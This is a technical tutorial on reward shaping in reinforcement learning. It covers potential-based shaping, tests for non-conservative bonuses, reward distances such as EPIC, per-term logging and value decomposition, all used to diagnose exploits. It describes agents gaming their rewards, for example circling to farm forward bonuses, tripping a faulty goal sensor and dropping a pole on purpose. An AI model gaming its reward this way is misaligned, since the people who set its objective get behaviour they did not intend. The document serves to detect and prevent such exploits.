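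A teaching example based on the paper by Ng and colleagues has four squares in a row leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the four squares also add 3 for a step forward, but they subtract 3 for a step back. The round trip then gives −2, the same as with no shaping.

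With a discount, the shaping rewards around a loop don't have to add up to zero. For a loop of k steps that starts and ends at state s, the discounted total must be

L = γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s).

The discounted shaping reward L around a loop of k steps is positive whenever the potential at the starting state is negative, so a positive L from one loop proves nothing. But we can solve the formula for the potential that a loop implies, −L / (1 − γᵏ), and all loops through the same state must imply the same potential.

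Suppose a shaping reward pays a robot 0.1 for each step in which it moves, and the discount is 0.9. Standing still is a one-step loop with a total of 0, which implies a potential of 0. Walking round a block of four squares gives a discounted total of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.344, which implies a potential of −0.344 / (1 − 0.656) = −1. No potential can be both 0 and −1 in the same state. The difference of 1 is the extra discounted reward the robot can collect by walking in circles for ever instead of standing still. The forward bonus in the earlier grid task fails the test in the same way.

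The agent can farm a surplus only if it can repeat the loop at will, so the test matters most where actions have predictable results. The surplus must also exceed the base reward the agent gives up by looping.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes a check that needs only two steps at a time. It takes two two-step routes with the same start and end, and subtracts one route's discounted reward from the other's. The paper calls the difference the curl, after a similar quantity in vector calculus. On a grid, for example, an agent can reach the diagonal square by going right and then up, or up and then right. If the agent gets a bonus of 1 for entering the square on the right, the curl is 1 rather than 0, so the bonus isn't potential-based.

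A potential-based reward has zero curl everywhere. A reward with zero curl everywhere is also potential-based if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state. A grid meets this condition if the agent can undo every move in one step.

### What the theorem proves in each direction

Ng and colleagues proved that if the shaping reward is potential-based, the base reward and the full reward have the same optimal policies, whatever the base reward is and however the environment responds to actions. They also proved that if the shaping reward is not potential-based, it changes the optimal policies for some environment and some base reward. The second result is less useful for diagnosis because it doesn't establish that the optimal policies change in the particular environment and with the particular base reward being examined.

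The engineer usually has only one environment and one base reward, and the shaping term may do no damage with that pair. If the intended policy earns 0.3 more base return than an exploit, and the shaping return always lies between 0 and 0.2, the exploit cannot earn a higher total return, whatever the shaping formula is. So a term that fails the loop test may have caused the exploit, but the engineer has to compare returns to find out.

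Rejecting every shaping term that lacks a guarantee would rule out some useful ones. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping code for small grid tasks and revise it after short training runs. They note that the code comes with no guarantee because it is not restricted to potential form, leaves out the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. Yet on a task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the revised code raised the success rate from 2.3 percent without shaping to 97.6 percent.

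Some shaping terms look potential-based but don't have the required form. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) discuss a cart that has to balance a pole, with a base reward that only penalises a crash. They suggest the shaping reward F = −|angle from upright| and say that it doesn't change the optimal policy. That would be true if the expression were the potential Φ, which is probably what the lecturer meant. But when it is given as a reward on every step, it can change the optimal policy. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and the best the controller can manage is a wobble that averages 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). At a discount of 0.99, wobbling forever gives a return of −0.05 / 0.01 = −5. Letting the pole fall over ten steps, at an average of 0.1 radians, gives about −2 including the crash. So the full reward favours crashing, although the base reward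 favours wobbling.

A designer who plans to reuse a shaping reward in many environments has more reason to insist on the potential-based form. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping remains the only safe kind even when the designer knows something about the environment, such as that it is a grid but not where the walls are. Once the environment is fully known, other terms can be harmless too. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a shaping reward with the same expected value for every action in every state does not alter the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

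### When a potential-based term can still be at fault

#### The episode ends with potential left over

When an episode ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent ended up. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the full reward, including shaping, is 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The first goal gives a higher full reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes almost any discount that people use.

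Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the goals. His solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero, so that the last step removes whatever potential the agent has built up. This applies to every state in which an episode stops, including one where the agent ran out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Leftover potential also matters when several agents learn together. Grześ shows that in a two-agent game, a large potential on a final state worth −10 can create a new equilibrium there, where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

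It's easy to set the potential to zero at the goal but forget to do so at the time limit. Suppose the agent starts at potential 0, the square beside the goal has potential 5, reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1, and there is no discount. With this mistake, the agent gets a full return of 1 for reaching the goal and 5 for waiting beside it until time runs out.

Whether to set the potential to zero at a time limit also depends on the learner. Some learning algorithms don't treat a time limit as the end of the task and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received afterwards. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so an accurate estimate already includes −Φ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover Φ(sₙ) from the shaping term. Setting the potential to zero would then leave the −Φ(sₙ) in the estimate uncancelled.

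Osei used the theorem to rule out shaping as a source of the cleaning robot's misbehaviour. The robot's episodes stop after 40 steps, so this conclusion depends on how much shaping is left over at the end. The discount of 0.95 reduces the final potential to about 13 percent of its value, and Osei also multiplied the shaping by 0.2. A robot that finishes ten squares from its next objective therefore has a leftover of about −0.26, while dealing with a patch of dirt earns 1. Osei's conclusion probably stands because the leftover is small by comparison.

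#### The shaping uses a different discount from the learner

The cancellation works only if the shaping formula uses the same γ as the learner. Leaving γ out gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which, as Grześ notes, loses the general guarantee when the learner discounts.

Suppose the square beside the goal has a potential of 2, the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the learner's discount is 0.99. With the correct formula, waiting on that square gives −0.02 per step, for a discounted total of −2 if the agent waits forever. Entering the goal gives 1 − 2 = −1, so entering is better by 1, just as it is under the base reward. If the designer leaves the discount out of the shaping term, waiting gives 0 and entering still gives −1, so the agent's best choice is to wait beside the goal forever.

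A designer who regards the task as undiscounted may write the shaping term without γ, but the agent will still learn with a discount of 0.99.

#### The potential depends on the action

A designer may want to recommend particular actions by giving each one its own potential. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate potentials still cancel in the discounted sum, but the initial term −Φ(s₀, a₀) remains, and the agent chooses a₀.

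In a task with one decision, suppose the good action has a task reward of 1 and the bad action 0. The designer gives the good action a potential Φ(s, a) of 5 to encourage it. The shaping term subtracts this potential, so the full return is 1 − 5 = −4 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and the agent prefers the bad action. The agent can recover the original order by adding Φ(s, a) to its estimate of each action before choosing. Jenner and colleagues show that action-dependent potentials, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003, cancel properly if the whole first and last transitions are held constant, and not only the first and last states.

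#### The potential depends on the past

Many bonuses reward doing something for the first time, so they depend on what happened earlier in the episode. The usual remedy is to include the record of past events in the state. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent collects numbered flags in order, and the state includes the flags it has collected. The potential rises with each flag, and the theorem still applies.

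The shaping terms cancel whatever the potential is a function of, provided that the agent loses on leaving each time step exactly what it gained on entering it, and that the final potential doesn't depend on the agent's choices. History-based potentials tend to break the second condition. If the potential is the number of rooms visited and nobody resets it at the end, an agent that visits five rooms and lets time run out keeps 5 points, even if finishing the task earns only 1.

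An ordinary one-off bonus has no subtraction. Wang and colleagues point out that it stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. Mirchandani and colleagues avoid this by giving each bonus once and then subtracting the bonuses, adjusted for the discount, at the end of every successful episode. Successful episodes then have the same return as without shaping. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so the bonuses have to be small. If the reward for success is 1, an agent that collects three bonuses of 0.5 could get a higher return by failing on purpose.

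#### The potential changes during training

Designers may also want to update a potential as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this can leave the optimal policies unchanged. In the form that Jenner and colleagues rederive, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time. The potential of a state at the moment the agent arrives is also the potential it loses when it leaves, so the sum cancels as before, and the starting and final terms need the same care.

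The proof does not cover a term that evaluates both potentials with the current version of Φ. Suppose the potential is high for novel states and falls as they become familiar. An agent enters a square when its potential is 5, and an update lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains 2 from the visit, and it can do the same on every new square. Fading out the shaping mid-episode causes a similar error. If the designer changes the shaping weight only between episodes, the terms still cancel within each one.

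### Measuring how far a term is from potential form

When a term fails the loop test, the next question is by how much. The engineer can look for the potential that comes closest to reproducing the shaping reward, by choosing Φ to minimise

Σ w(s, a, s′) × [F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]².

The sum runs over transitions, and the weight w might be how often each transition occurs in saved runs. This is an ordinary least-squares fit. The remainder is the part of the shaping term that the potential cannot reproduce.

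Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward on a finite set of states splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a remainder they call divergence-free. This means that at each state, the weighted total of the remainder on moves out equals γ times the weighted total on moves in. The remainder has the smallest squared size of any reward that adding potential-based shaping to the original can produce.

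In an example with two squares, A and B, no discount and equal weights, the designer gives a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B.

| Move | Bonus | Potential-based part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-fitting potential is 0.5 higher at B than at A. The remainder, which is the part of the bonus that could cause an exploit, adds 0.5 for every move in either direction, so it rewards the agent simply for moving. An engineer who sees an agent going back and forth between A and B would find the explanation in the last column.

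The engineer can then rescore the exploit and the reference policy with the remainder alone. The potential-based part contributes only its starting and final terms, so if those terms match for the two policies, their remainder returns differ by the same amount as their shaping returns. Plotting the remainder step by step also shows where in the episode the exploit gains its advantage. In a large task, the engineer can approximate Φ with a small neural network trained on sampled transitions. The sample needs to include the exploit, because a network fitted only to ordinary behaviour could have a small average error and still miss the exploit's loop.

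A limit on the largest remainder is more useful than a small average. If the remainder is at most ε in size on every step, it can change any policy's return by at most ε / (1 − γ). The best policy for the full reward then loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) of base return, provided that the potential's starting and final terms are harmless. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.2. The factor 1 / (1 − γ), here 100, arises because the agent can collect a small error on every step.

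#### Reward distances

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly and gives the difference as a single number. The aim was to judge rewards learned from human data without having to train an agent on them, since a trained agent may behave badly either because the reward is wrong or because training failed.

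EPIC starts by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If R is shaped with a potential Φ, raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1 but raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by 1, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2). The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by potential-based shaping, constant shifts and changes of scale.

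To test a shaping reward, the engineer computes the distance between the base reward and the full reward. If the shaping is potential-based, the distance is 0. A distance of 0 does not show whether the base reward is correct, because adding potential-based shaping to a base reward with a faulty goal sensor also gives a distance of 0.

A small distance limits how much the shaping can cost. Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is best for one reward loses at most

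16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

when scored on the other reward, R. Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of R, and K measures how badly the sample under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies actually make. If the sample is uniform over all transitions, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid of 25 squares and 4 actions, that is 2,500, and at a discount of 0.99 the loss could be up to 4 million times the distance times the size of the reward. The guarantee therefore has practical force only when the distance is very close to 0 or the sample resembles what the optimal policies do.

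A reward can be far from the original without doing harm. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so training on a different reward can't make the agent do worse, however far that reward is from the original. They conclude that no reward distance can guarantee a minimum loss in arbitrary environments.

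Another problem with EPIC is that it draws the two ends of a transition independently, so it evaluates rewards on moves that cannot happen, such as a jump across the grid. Jenner and colleagues warn that this can make the distance unreasonably large, and their own standard form uses only possible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned rewards are inaccurate on impossible moves, which lie outside the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that cover only a few of the possible transitions. *STARC* (2023) raises a more basic objection, proving that no distance built like EPIC is "sound". Roughly, a distance is sound if a small value always guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

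The remainder is more useful than the distance for diagnosing one exploit, because it shows which moves earn the surplus. The distance is better for screening many candidate shaping rewards before any training.

### The same optimal policy but a different agent

Designers add potential-based shaping to change how the agent learns, but it can make learning worse. According to the slides from Brown University, a terrible potential can slow training and waste exploration, even though the optimal policy stays the same.

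Adding a constant c to the potential changes every shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c. This doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, but it can affect exploration. Many learners start by estimating that every action is worth 0. If the first rewards are slightly negative, untried actions look better and the agent explores. If they are positive, the agent tends to repeat whatever it did first.

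A common choice of potential is minus the distance to the goal. At 200 squares from the goal and a discount of 0.99, a step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 2.99, standing still earns 2, and a step away earns 1.01. Over the whole episode, these rewards cancel correctly, but an agent that has just started learning sees a positive reward for walking the wrong way.

The cleaning robot shows how a potential can lead an agent to an exploit without making the exploit more valuable. Osei's potential drew the robot towards the nearest dirt. Once there, the robot could cover the dirt with a single action, whereas delivering it meant picking it up, carrying it to the bin and dropping it. The shaping may well have helped the robot find the rug sooner.

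A potential can also get an agent stuck. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and a wall is in the way. The agent soon learns to press against the wall, because going round it means first moving away from the goal. Going round has the higher base return and the higher full return, so this counts as a learning failure. But as with the +5 pits in Jueng's grid, changing the reward may be a better fix than more exploration. Ng and colleagues suggest a potential close to the value of each state under the optimal policy, which here means using the walking distance round the wall instead of the straight-line distance.

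## What do logs of each reward term show, and when do they mislead?

If a shaping term's formula doesn't show whether the exploit comes from that term, the training log is usually the next thing to check. Most training software already writes one, covering thousands of episodes that nobody will watch. But a log of only the total reward is of little use for finding the faulty term, because every exploit earns a high total.

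To trace an exploit, an engineer needs four things for each episode:

- the total of every reward term, after multiplying it by its weight
- the task metric
- the length of the episode
- the reason it ended, such as success, failure or a time limit

Take the earlier grid task, with its forward bonus of 0.02 and the faulty goal sensor. A log without discounting would show these totals for the three behaviours:

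| Behaviour | Goal term | Forward bonus | Total | Steps | Ended by | Really at the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 20 | Goal sensor | Yes |
| Circle | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 640 | Time limit | No |
| Trip the sensor | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5 | Goal sensor | No |

The separate terms show that the circling agent's reward consists entirely of bonuses. They don't help with the agent that trips the sensor, because its goal term is the same as that of an agent that reaches the goal. The sensor-tripping agent's five-step episodes are suspicious, since the goal is 20 steps away, but only the task metric proves that it never arrived. However, if the engineer computes the success rate from the same sensor, the log will show 100 percent.

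The reason an episode ended matters most when failure can cut it short. In the earlier cart and pole example, the shaping means that the agent earns more reward by dropping the pole than by balancing it. With episodes of up to 500 steps, a log would show about −25 for balancing and −2 for dropping the pole within ten steps, so the total reward improves as the agent learns to drop it. An engineer would notice the problem from the episode length, which falls from 500 to 10, and from the column that records why each episode ended. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for training agents from demonstrations, the conditions for ending an episode need careful design by hand in each environment.

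Current tools differ in which reward and episode data they provide. Gymnasium, a library of environments, has a wrapper that adds each finished episode's length and total reward to the environment's info fields, but it doesn't split the reward into terms. PyTorch's *RewardSum* keeps a running total for each of several reward signals if the environment supplies them separately. Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, has one manager that computes the rewards and another that computes the signals for ending an episode.

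mjlab, a similar framework, comes closest to recording everything. It logs each reward term under its own name and separates time limits from failures. It also has a place for the task metric. mjlab's *Metrics* page describes quantities that carry no weight and have no effect on training, which the software logs beside the rewards. By default it averages a metric over the steps of the episode. A success flag that becomes true only on the last of 20 steps would come out as 0.05, so mjlab has a setting that reports the final step instead.

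### The usual sign of a shaping artifact

When an agent exploits a shaping term, that term typically climbs throughout training while the task metric stays flat. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises engineers to check whether an agent favours a single component of the reward, since some components are easier to optimise than others. It also warns that an agent may earn more by exploiting an intermediate reward than by pursuing the true one.

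Wang and colleagues' system for revising shaping code automatically checks for this pattern. After each 500-episode training run, called a probe, a program turns the results into warnings for the language model that writes the code. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

In DoorKey-8×8, the task with the key and the locked door, one of the generated reward functions gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect the bonus and completed the task in only about 5 percent of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding and describe it as one of the most damaging failures they observed.

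Their rule triggers a reward-hacking warning when the mean shaped reward (called the full reward here) is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. They call the rule a heuristic and not proof of reward hacking. At 0.02 per forward step, an agent passes 0.5 after 26 forward steps, so one that is only wandering early in training could trigger the warning.

The rule can also misjudge an agent that is learning well. Suppose the reward function gives one-off bonuses of 0.3 each for picking up the key and opening the door. An agent that has learned both steps but hasn't found the goal averages 0.6 with no successes, so it gets the same warning as a circling agent. An engineer with a log of each term could tell the two agents apart, because the key and door bonuses stop at 0.3 each, while the circling agent's forward bonus keeps growing until the episode ends.

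### How well the warning rule worked

Wang and colleagues tested each of their warnings by rerunning the whole process without it, averaging each result over three runs with different random seeds. Without the reward-hacking warning, the success rate rose from 71 to 100 percent on KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task with several subgoals, but only from 93 to 95 percent on DoorKey-8×8. They concluded that false alarms from the warning had led the language model to rewrite reward functions that already worked.

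That explanation is plausible, but the same experiment gives a reason to doubt the number. Another warning, for stalled learning, needs more than 1,000 probe episodes before it can appear. The probes had only 500, so it never appeared. Yet when Wang and colleagues switched it off, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71 to 18 percent. Switching off a warning that never appeared can't have caused this 53-point drop, so the drop must come from variation between reruns. A gain of 29 points is well within that variation.

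The results of the default method vary just as much. Across experiments, the same settings produced average success rates on KeyCorridor of 35, 40, 53, 55, 71 and 87 percent. The highest figure comes from the main experiment, which used ten seeds, and the others come from experiments with three to five seeds.

This makes the tests of the rule's thresholds hard to interpret. The table gives average success rates when Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time, with the default value in the middle.

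| Setting | Values tried | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above which the warning appears | 0.3 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 80 / 94 / 99 | 74 / 53 / 48 |
| Success rate below which it appears | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 90 / 95 / 86 | 47 / 35 / 32 |
| Threshold for stalled learning (never active) | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 80 / 94 / 66 | 100 / 53 / 69 |
| Probe length in episodes | 300 / 500 / 800 | 67 / 100 / 98 | 49 / 40 / 100 |

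Each probe length had three runs, and each threshold had up to five. On KeyCorridor the standard deviations were between 36 and 52 percentage points, except in the two cells where every run succeeded, one of which was for the threshold that was never active. The results for the active thresholds are no more spread out than those for the inactive one, so they can't show which values are best. Wang and colleagues keep 0.2 as their bound on success but don't claim that it separates reward hacking from acceptable shaping in general.

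The case for longer probes is a little better. All three 800-episode runs succeeded on KeyCorridor, and an agent with more time to learn is less likely to be mistaken for an exploiter just because it is halfway through the task. On DoorKey-8×8, two of the three 300-episode runs succeeded and the other ended at 0 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the warnings helped the language model more than the raw numbers did. One version of the prompt contained only the success rate and mean reward. Another added a fixed list of common mistakes in reward design, and the full version added the specific warnings from the probe.

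| Task | Numbers only | Numbers and fixed list | Numbers, list and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |

The fixed list helped a great deal on KeyCorridor. Specific warnings added 10 points on one task and 16 on the other, but with ten seeds neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the method's success may therefore come from a general reminder of what tends to go wrong, and there is only weak evidence that the logs identified the particular fault.

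The rule failed badly outside these grid tasks. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. Neither task has a success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero next to a mean reward of about 2,000. This combination set off the warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing shaping that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the mean return in the two halves of the probe. That ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve either robot's performance.

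For Hopper, the problem was too little training. An agent trained on the environment's original reward for 1,600 episodes, the same total as the whole repair process, reached a return of 882. The repair process reached 525 with the original rule and 472 with the new rule, which had a shorter final run. A learning failure had triggered the warning about the reward, and training for more episodes would have worked better than rewriting the reward.

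### Why a rising term may not be the cause

A learning failure can produce the same pattern. If the designer of the grid task cuts the forward bonus to 0.005 and the agent still circles, the log shows the total bonus climbing to 3.2 per episode with a success rate of zero. Yet finishing has the higher return at the learner's discount of 0.99.

A flaw in the base reward can also make reward rise while the task metric stays flat. In Osei's cleaning robot, the base sensor reward and the shaping reward could both have risen while deliveries stayed at zero. A plot of the shaping term alone would miss the flaw, so the log needs a separate line for the base reward. If the base reward also rises while the task metric stays flat, it is rewarding the wrong behaviour, regardless of the shaping.

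#### Large terms that make no difference

It is tempting to blame whichever term has the largest total. But a term that pays every policy the same amount can't affect which policy is best, however large it is. Suppose a robot should learn to walk, each episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and the robot gets 1 per step for staying in play. The robot learns to stand still. Leaving discounting aside, its log might compare with that of a walking robot like this:

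| Term | Standing still | Walking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in play | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Forward progress | 0 | 120 | −120 |
| Effort penalty | −10 | −150 | +140 |
| Total | 990 | 970 | +20 |

The largest term contributes nothing to the difference. Standing still earns more because of the effort penalty, which is small in the exploiting agent's log. That log alone isn't enough to fill in the last column, so this test also needs a reference policy. If none is available, an earlier version of the agent may work, provided it was still trying to walk.

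The same term can become important if the rules for ending an episode change. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that walks and falls after 300 steps loses 700 points, so the reward for staying in play strongly discourages it from trying to walk.

#### Rates and totals

mjlab's *Rewards* page explains that the software divides each term's episode total by the episode's duration. This makes runs with different episode lengths easier to compare, but it can hide circling. In the grid task, the agent that circles and the agent that finishes both earn a forward bonus of 0.02 per step, so the two rates are identical. The agent that finishes also has a goal term of 0.05 per step, which gives it a total rate of 0.07 against 0.02. Measured as a rate, finishing looks better, but the circling agent has the higher return, and the return is what training increases.

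The logged values depend on which duration the software divides by. If it divides by the longest permitted episode, 640 steps here, every total shrinks by the same factor and circling still stands out. An engineer should check which duration the code uses before comparing two curves. By default, mjlab also multiplies rewards by the length of a simulation step, so that running the simulator at a higher frequency doesn't inflate the totals.

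#### Totals without discounting

Most logs add up the rewards without discounting them. This can make harmless shaping look like the cause of an exploit. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the discount is 0.99, and the agent starts ten squares away. If it stands still, each step earns

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1,

so after 640 steps the log shows 64 from the shaping term. If it walks straight to the goal, the ten steps earn between 1.09 and 1.00 each, for a total of 10.45. The log appears to show that the shaping pays six times as much for standing still. With discounting, the shaping return is 9.98 for standing still and exactly 10 for walking, as the cancellation of potential-based terms requires.

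The gap comes from adding up terms that cancel only when each has its discount. Over n steps, the undiscounted total of a potential-based term is

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(sₙ)).

The logged shaping total rises with every step the agent waits in a state with a negative potential, and falls if the potential is positive. For example, if an agent waits for 640 steps where the potential is 5, the log shows −32 from the shaping term, so a designer might think the shaping discourages waiting when it is neutral.

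The remedy is to log a second total for each term, with each reward multiplied by γ raised to the number of steps so far. This discounted total can hide an exploit that starts late in an episode. At a discount of 0.99, a gain of 1 on step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the discounted return from the start, although it is worth the full 1 to the agent on that step. For late exploits, the engineer should start discounting from the step at which the agent departs from the intended behaviour.

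#### Rewards that the agent never received

Logs usually record each term before the learning algorithm processes the reward. If the algorithm then clips the total, the log, like runs rescored with the original formula, doesn't show the reward the agent learns from. Suppose every step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.9, arriving earns a further 1, and the algorithm clips each step's total to between −1 and 1. The last step should earn 1.9, but the agent gets 1, only 0.1 more than for the step before. The log still shows a goal term of 1, so an engineer who trusted it would overestimate the extra reward for arriving by a factor of ten.

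Normalising can cause a similar mismatch. PyTorch's debugging guide suggests keeping rewards between −1 and 1 or adjusting them by their running mean and standard deviation. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is harmless, but the running standard deviation changes during training, so a bonus of 0.02 may count for more at one stage than at another. Subtracting the mean does more damage. If the mean reward is 0.05 per step, subtracting it penalises every step by 0.05, which can give the agent a reason to end episodes early that appears in none of the logged terms.

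The guide also suggests multiplying the components of a reward instead of adding them. A designer might do this to stop the agent from collecting one component and ignoring the rest, since the product is zero whenever any factor is zero. The designer can still log every factor, but the reward is no longer a sum that can be divided into a base part and a shaping part.

#### Errors in the log itself

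Some software logs an episode only when it ends, which gives short episodes too much weight. For instance, mjlab averages over the copies of the environment that are resetting. Suppose each copy keeps the same layout, and the agent finishes in 20 steps in half the copies but circles for 640 steps in the other half. Then 32 successful episodes end for every one spent circling, so the logged success rate is 97 percent even though the agent circles in half the copies.

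Bugs can also distort the logged numbers. A GitHub user reported that Isaac Lab's training software averaged old reward and termination values in again when no environment had reset since the last entry. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* records an August 2025 fix to the log of why episodes ended, which had counted only the causes active at the moment of a reset. Another GitHub user found that a training script for Atari games added the returns of two rounds together if the first had reached its time limit. In the grid task, such a bug would log a return of 14.2 for an honest 20-step run that came right after a circling episode.

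Setting a reward term's weight to zero can also remove the term from the logs. The code for walking robots in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* discards any zero-weight term before training begins, and neverorfrog's *task layer*, a walk-through of mjlab's code, shows that mjlab's reward manager skips such terms too. An engineer who sets the forward bonus to zero therefore loses the record of how much the agent moves forward, which is the first thing they would want to know about the new agent. They can keep the record by also logging forward movement as a metric.

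### Learning a separate value for each term

A log contains only the rewards for what the agent did. To find out why it chose one action over another, we also need its estimate of the return from the alternative. Many learning algorithms already learn such estimates, in the form of a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the estimated discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) splits this estimate into one part for each reward term.

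If the reward is a weighted sum of terms, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ, then for any policy

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a).

Here Qᵢ is the expected discounted total from term i alone. The formula holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. In practice, the engineer gives the neural network that estimates Q one output per term and trains each output on its own term. The agent still chooses its actions by the weighted sum of the outputs.

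Suppose the circling agent in the grid task is standing next to the goal, with a bonus of 0.02, a discount of 0.99 and the time limit far away. Accurate estimates would be:

| Action | Goal term | Forward bonus | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Turn away and go on circling | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The goal term favours entering by 1, and the bonus favours circling by 1.98. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) to explain an agent's choices to its users. Their method applies to agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. The Hybrid Reward Architecture instead estimates what each term would return if the agent maximised only that term. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this doesn't lead to the best overall policy. It is also the wrong estimate for diagnosis, because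 the agent was trained to maximise the sum.

#### Measuring a term's influence

A robot that sets the force of each motor has infinitely many possible actions, so there is no short list to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ask how much the agent's choice would change if one term were missing. Ideally this would mean finding the best policy with and without the term, but that requires training again for each term. They use the effect on a single small improvement of the current action instead, and call it the term's influence:

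influence of term i = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖.

Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum without term i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, which points in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. The bars denote the length of the difference, and λ is the step size. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the influence is λ times the steepness of wᵢQᵢ at the chosen action.

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the idea with three reward terms and an action that consists of two numbers. Term 2 has a high influence because without it, the agent's action would move towards the one that maximizes term 1. Term 1 has a low influence because term 2 outweighs it. Term 3 has a large value, but it has little influence because that value is almost the same for every action. The reward for staying in play in the walking robot table is the same kind of term, and the influence measure detects it without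 a reference policy.

It also avoids the misleading results that undiscounted totals can give. In a task that never ends, a potential-based term has an expected discounted return of −Φ(s) for every action, so it does not affect which action is best. For the agent ten squares from the goal, the shaping term is worth about 10 whether the agent stands still or walks.

High influence is harder to interpret. When the agent has found the action with the highest Q, and that action is within the motors' limits, the slopes of all the terms add up to zero. With two terms, the slopes are equal and opposite, so each term has half of the total influence even if one has almost entirely determined the action. The measure shows which terms affect a decision, but a term with a strong effect may be pushing the action in the right direction.

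#### What the method found in practice

MacGlashan and colleagues tried these tools on Lunar Lander and on a two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles. For Lunar Lander, they averaged each term's influence over ten training runs. The crash penalty had a strong influence at first that later weakened. The landing reward had no meaningful influence in the earliest part of training, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. They read this as a possible sign that the agent relied too much on shaping. But their agents did learn to land, so a large influence from shaping rewards doesn't by itself establish a shaping artifact.

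A different check on Lunar Lander compared the return the agent expected from each reward term with the return it went on to receive. The two matched well except for the landing reward, where the estimate was flat at the end of the episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during that time, so the agent couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. Adding a measure of the time since the spacecraft stopped moving made the estimates much better. An engineer who saw only a poorly learned landing term might have raised its weight, even though the problem had nothing to do with the reward's size.

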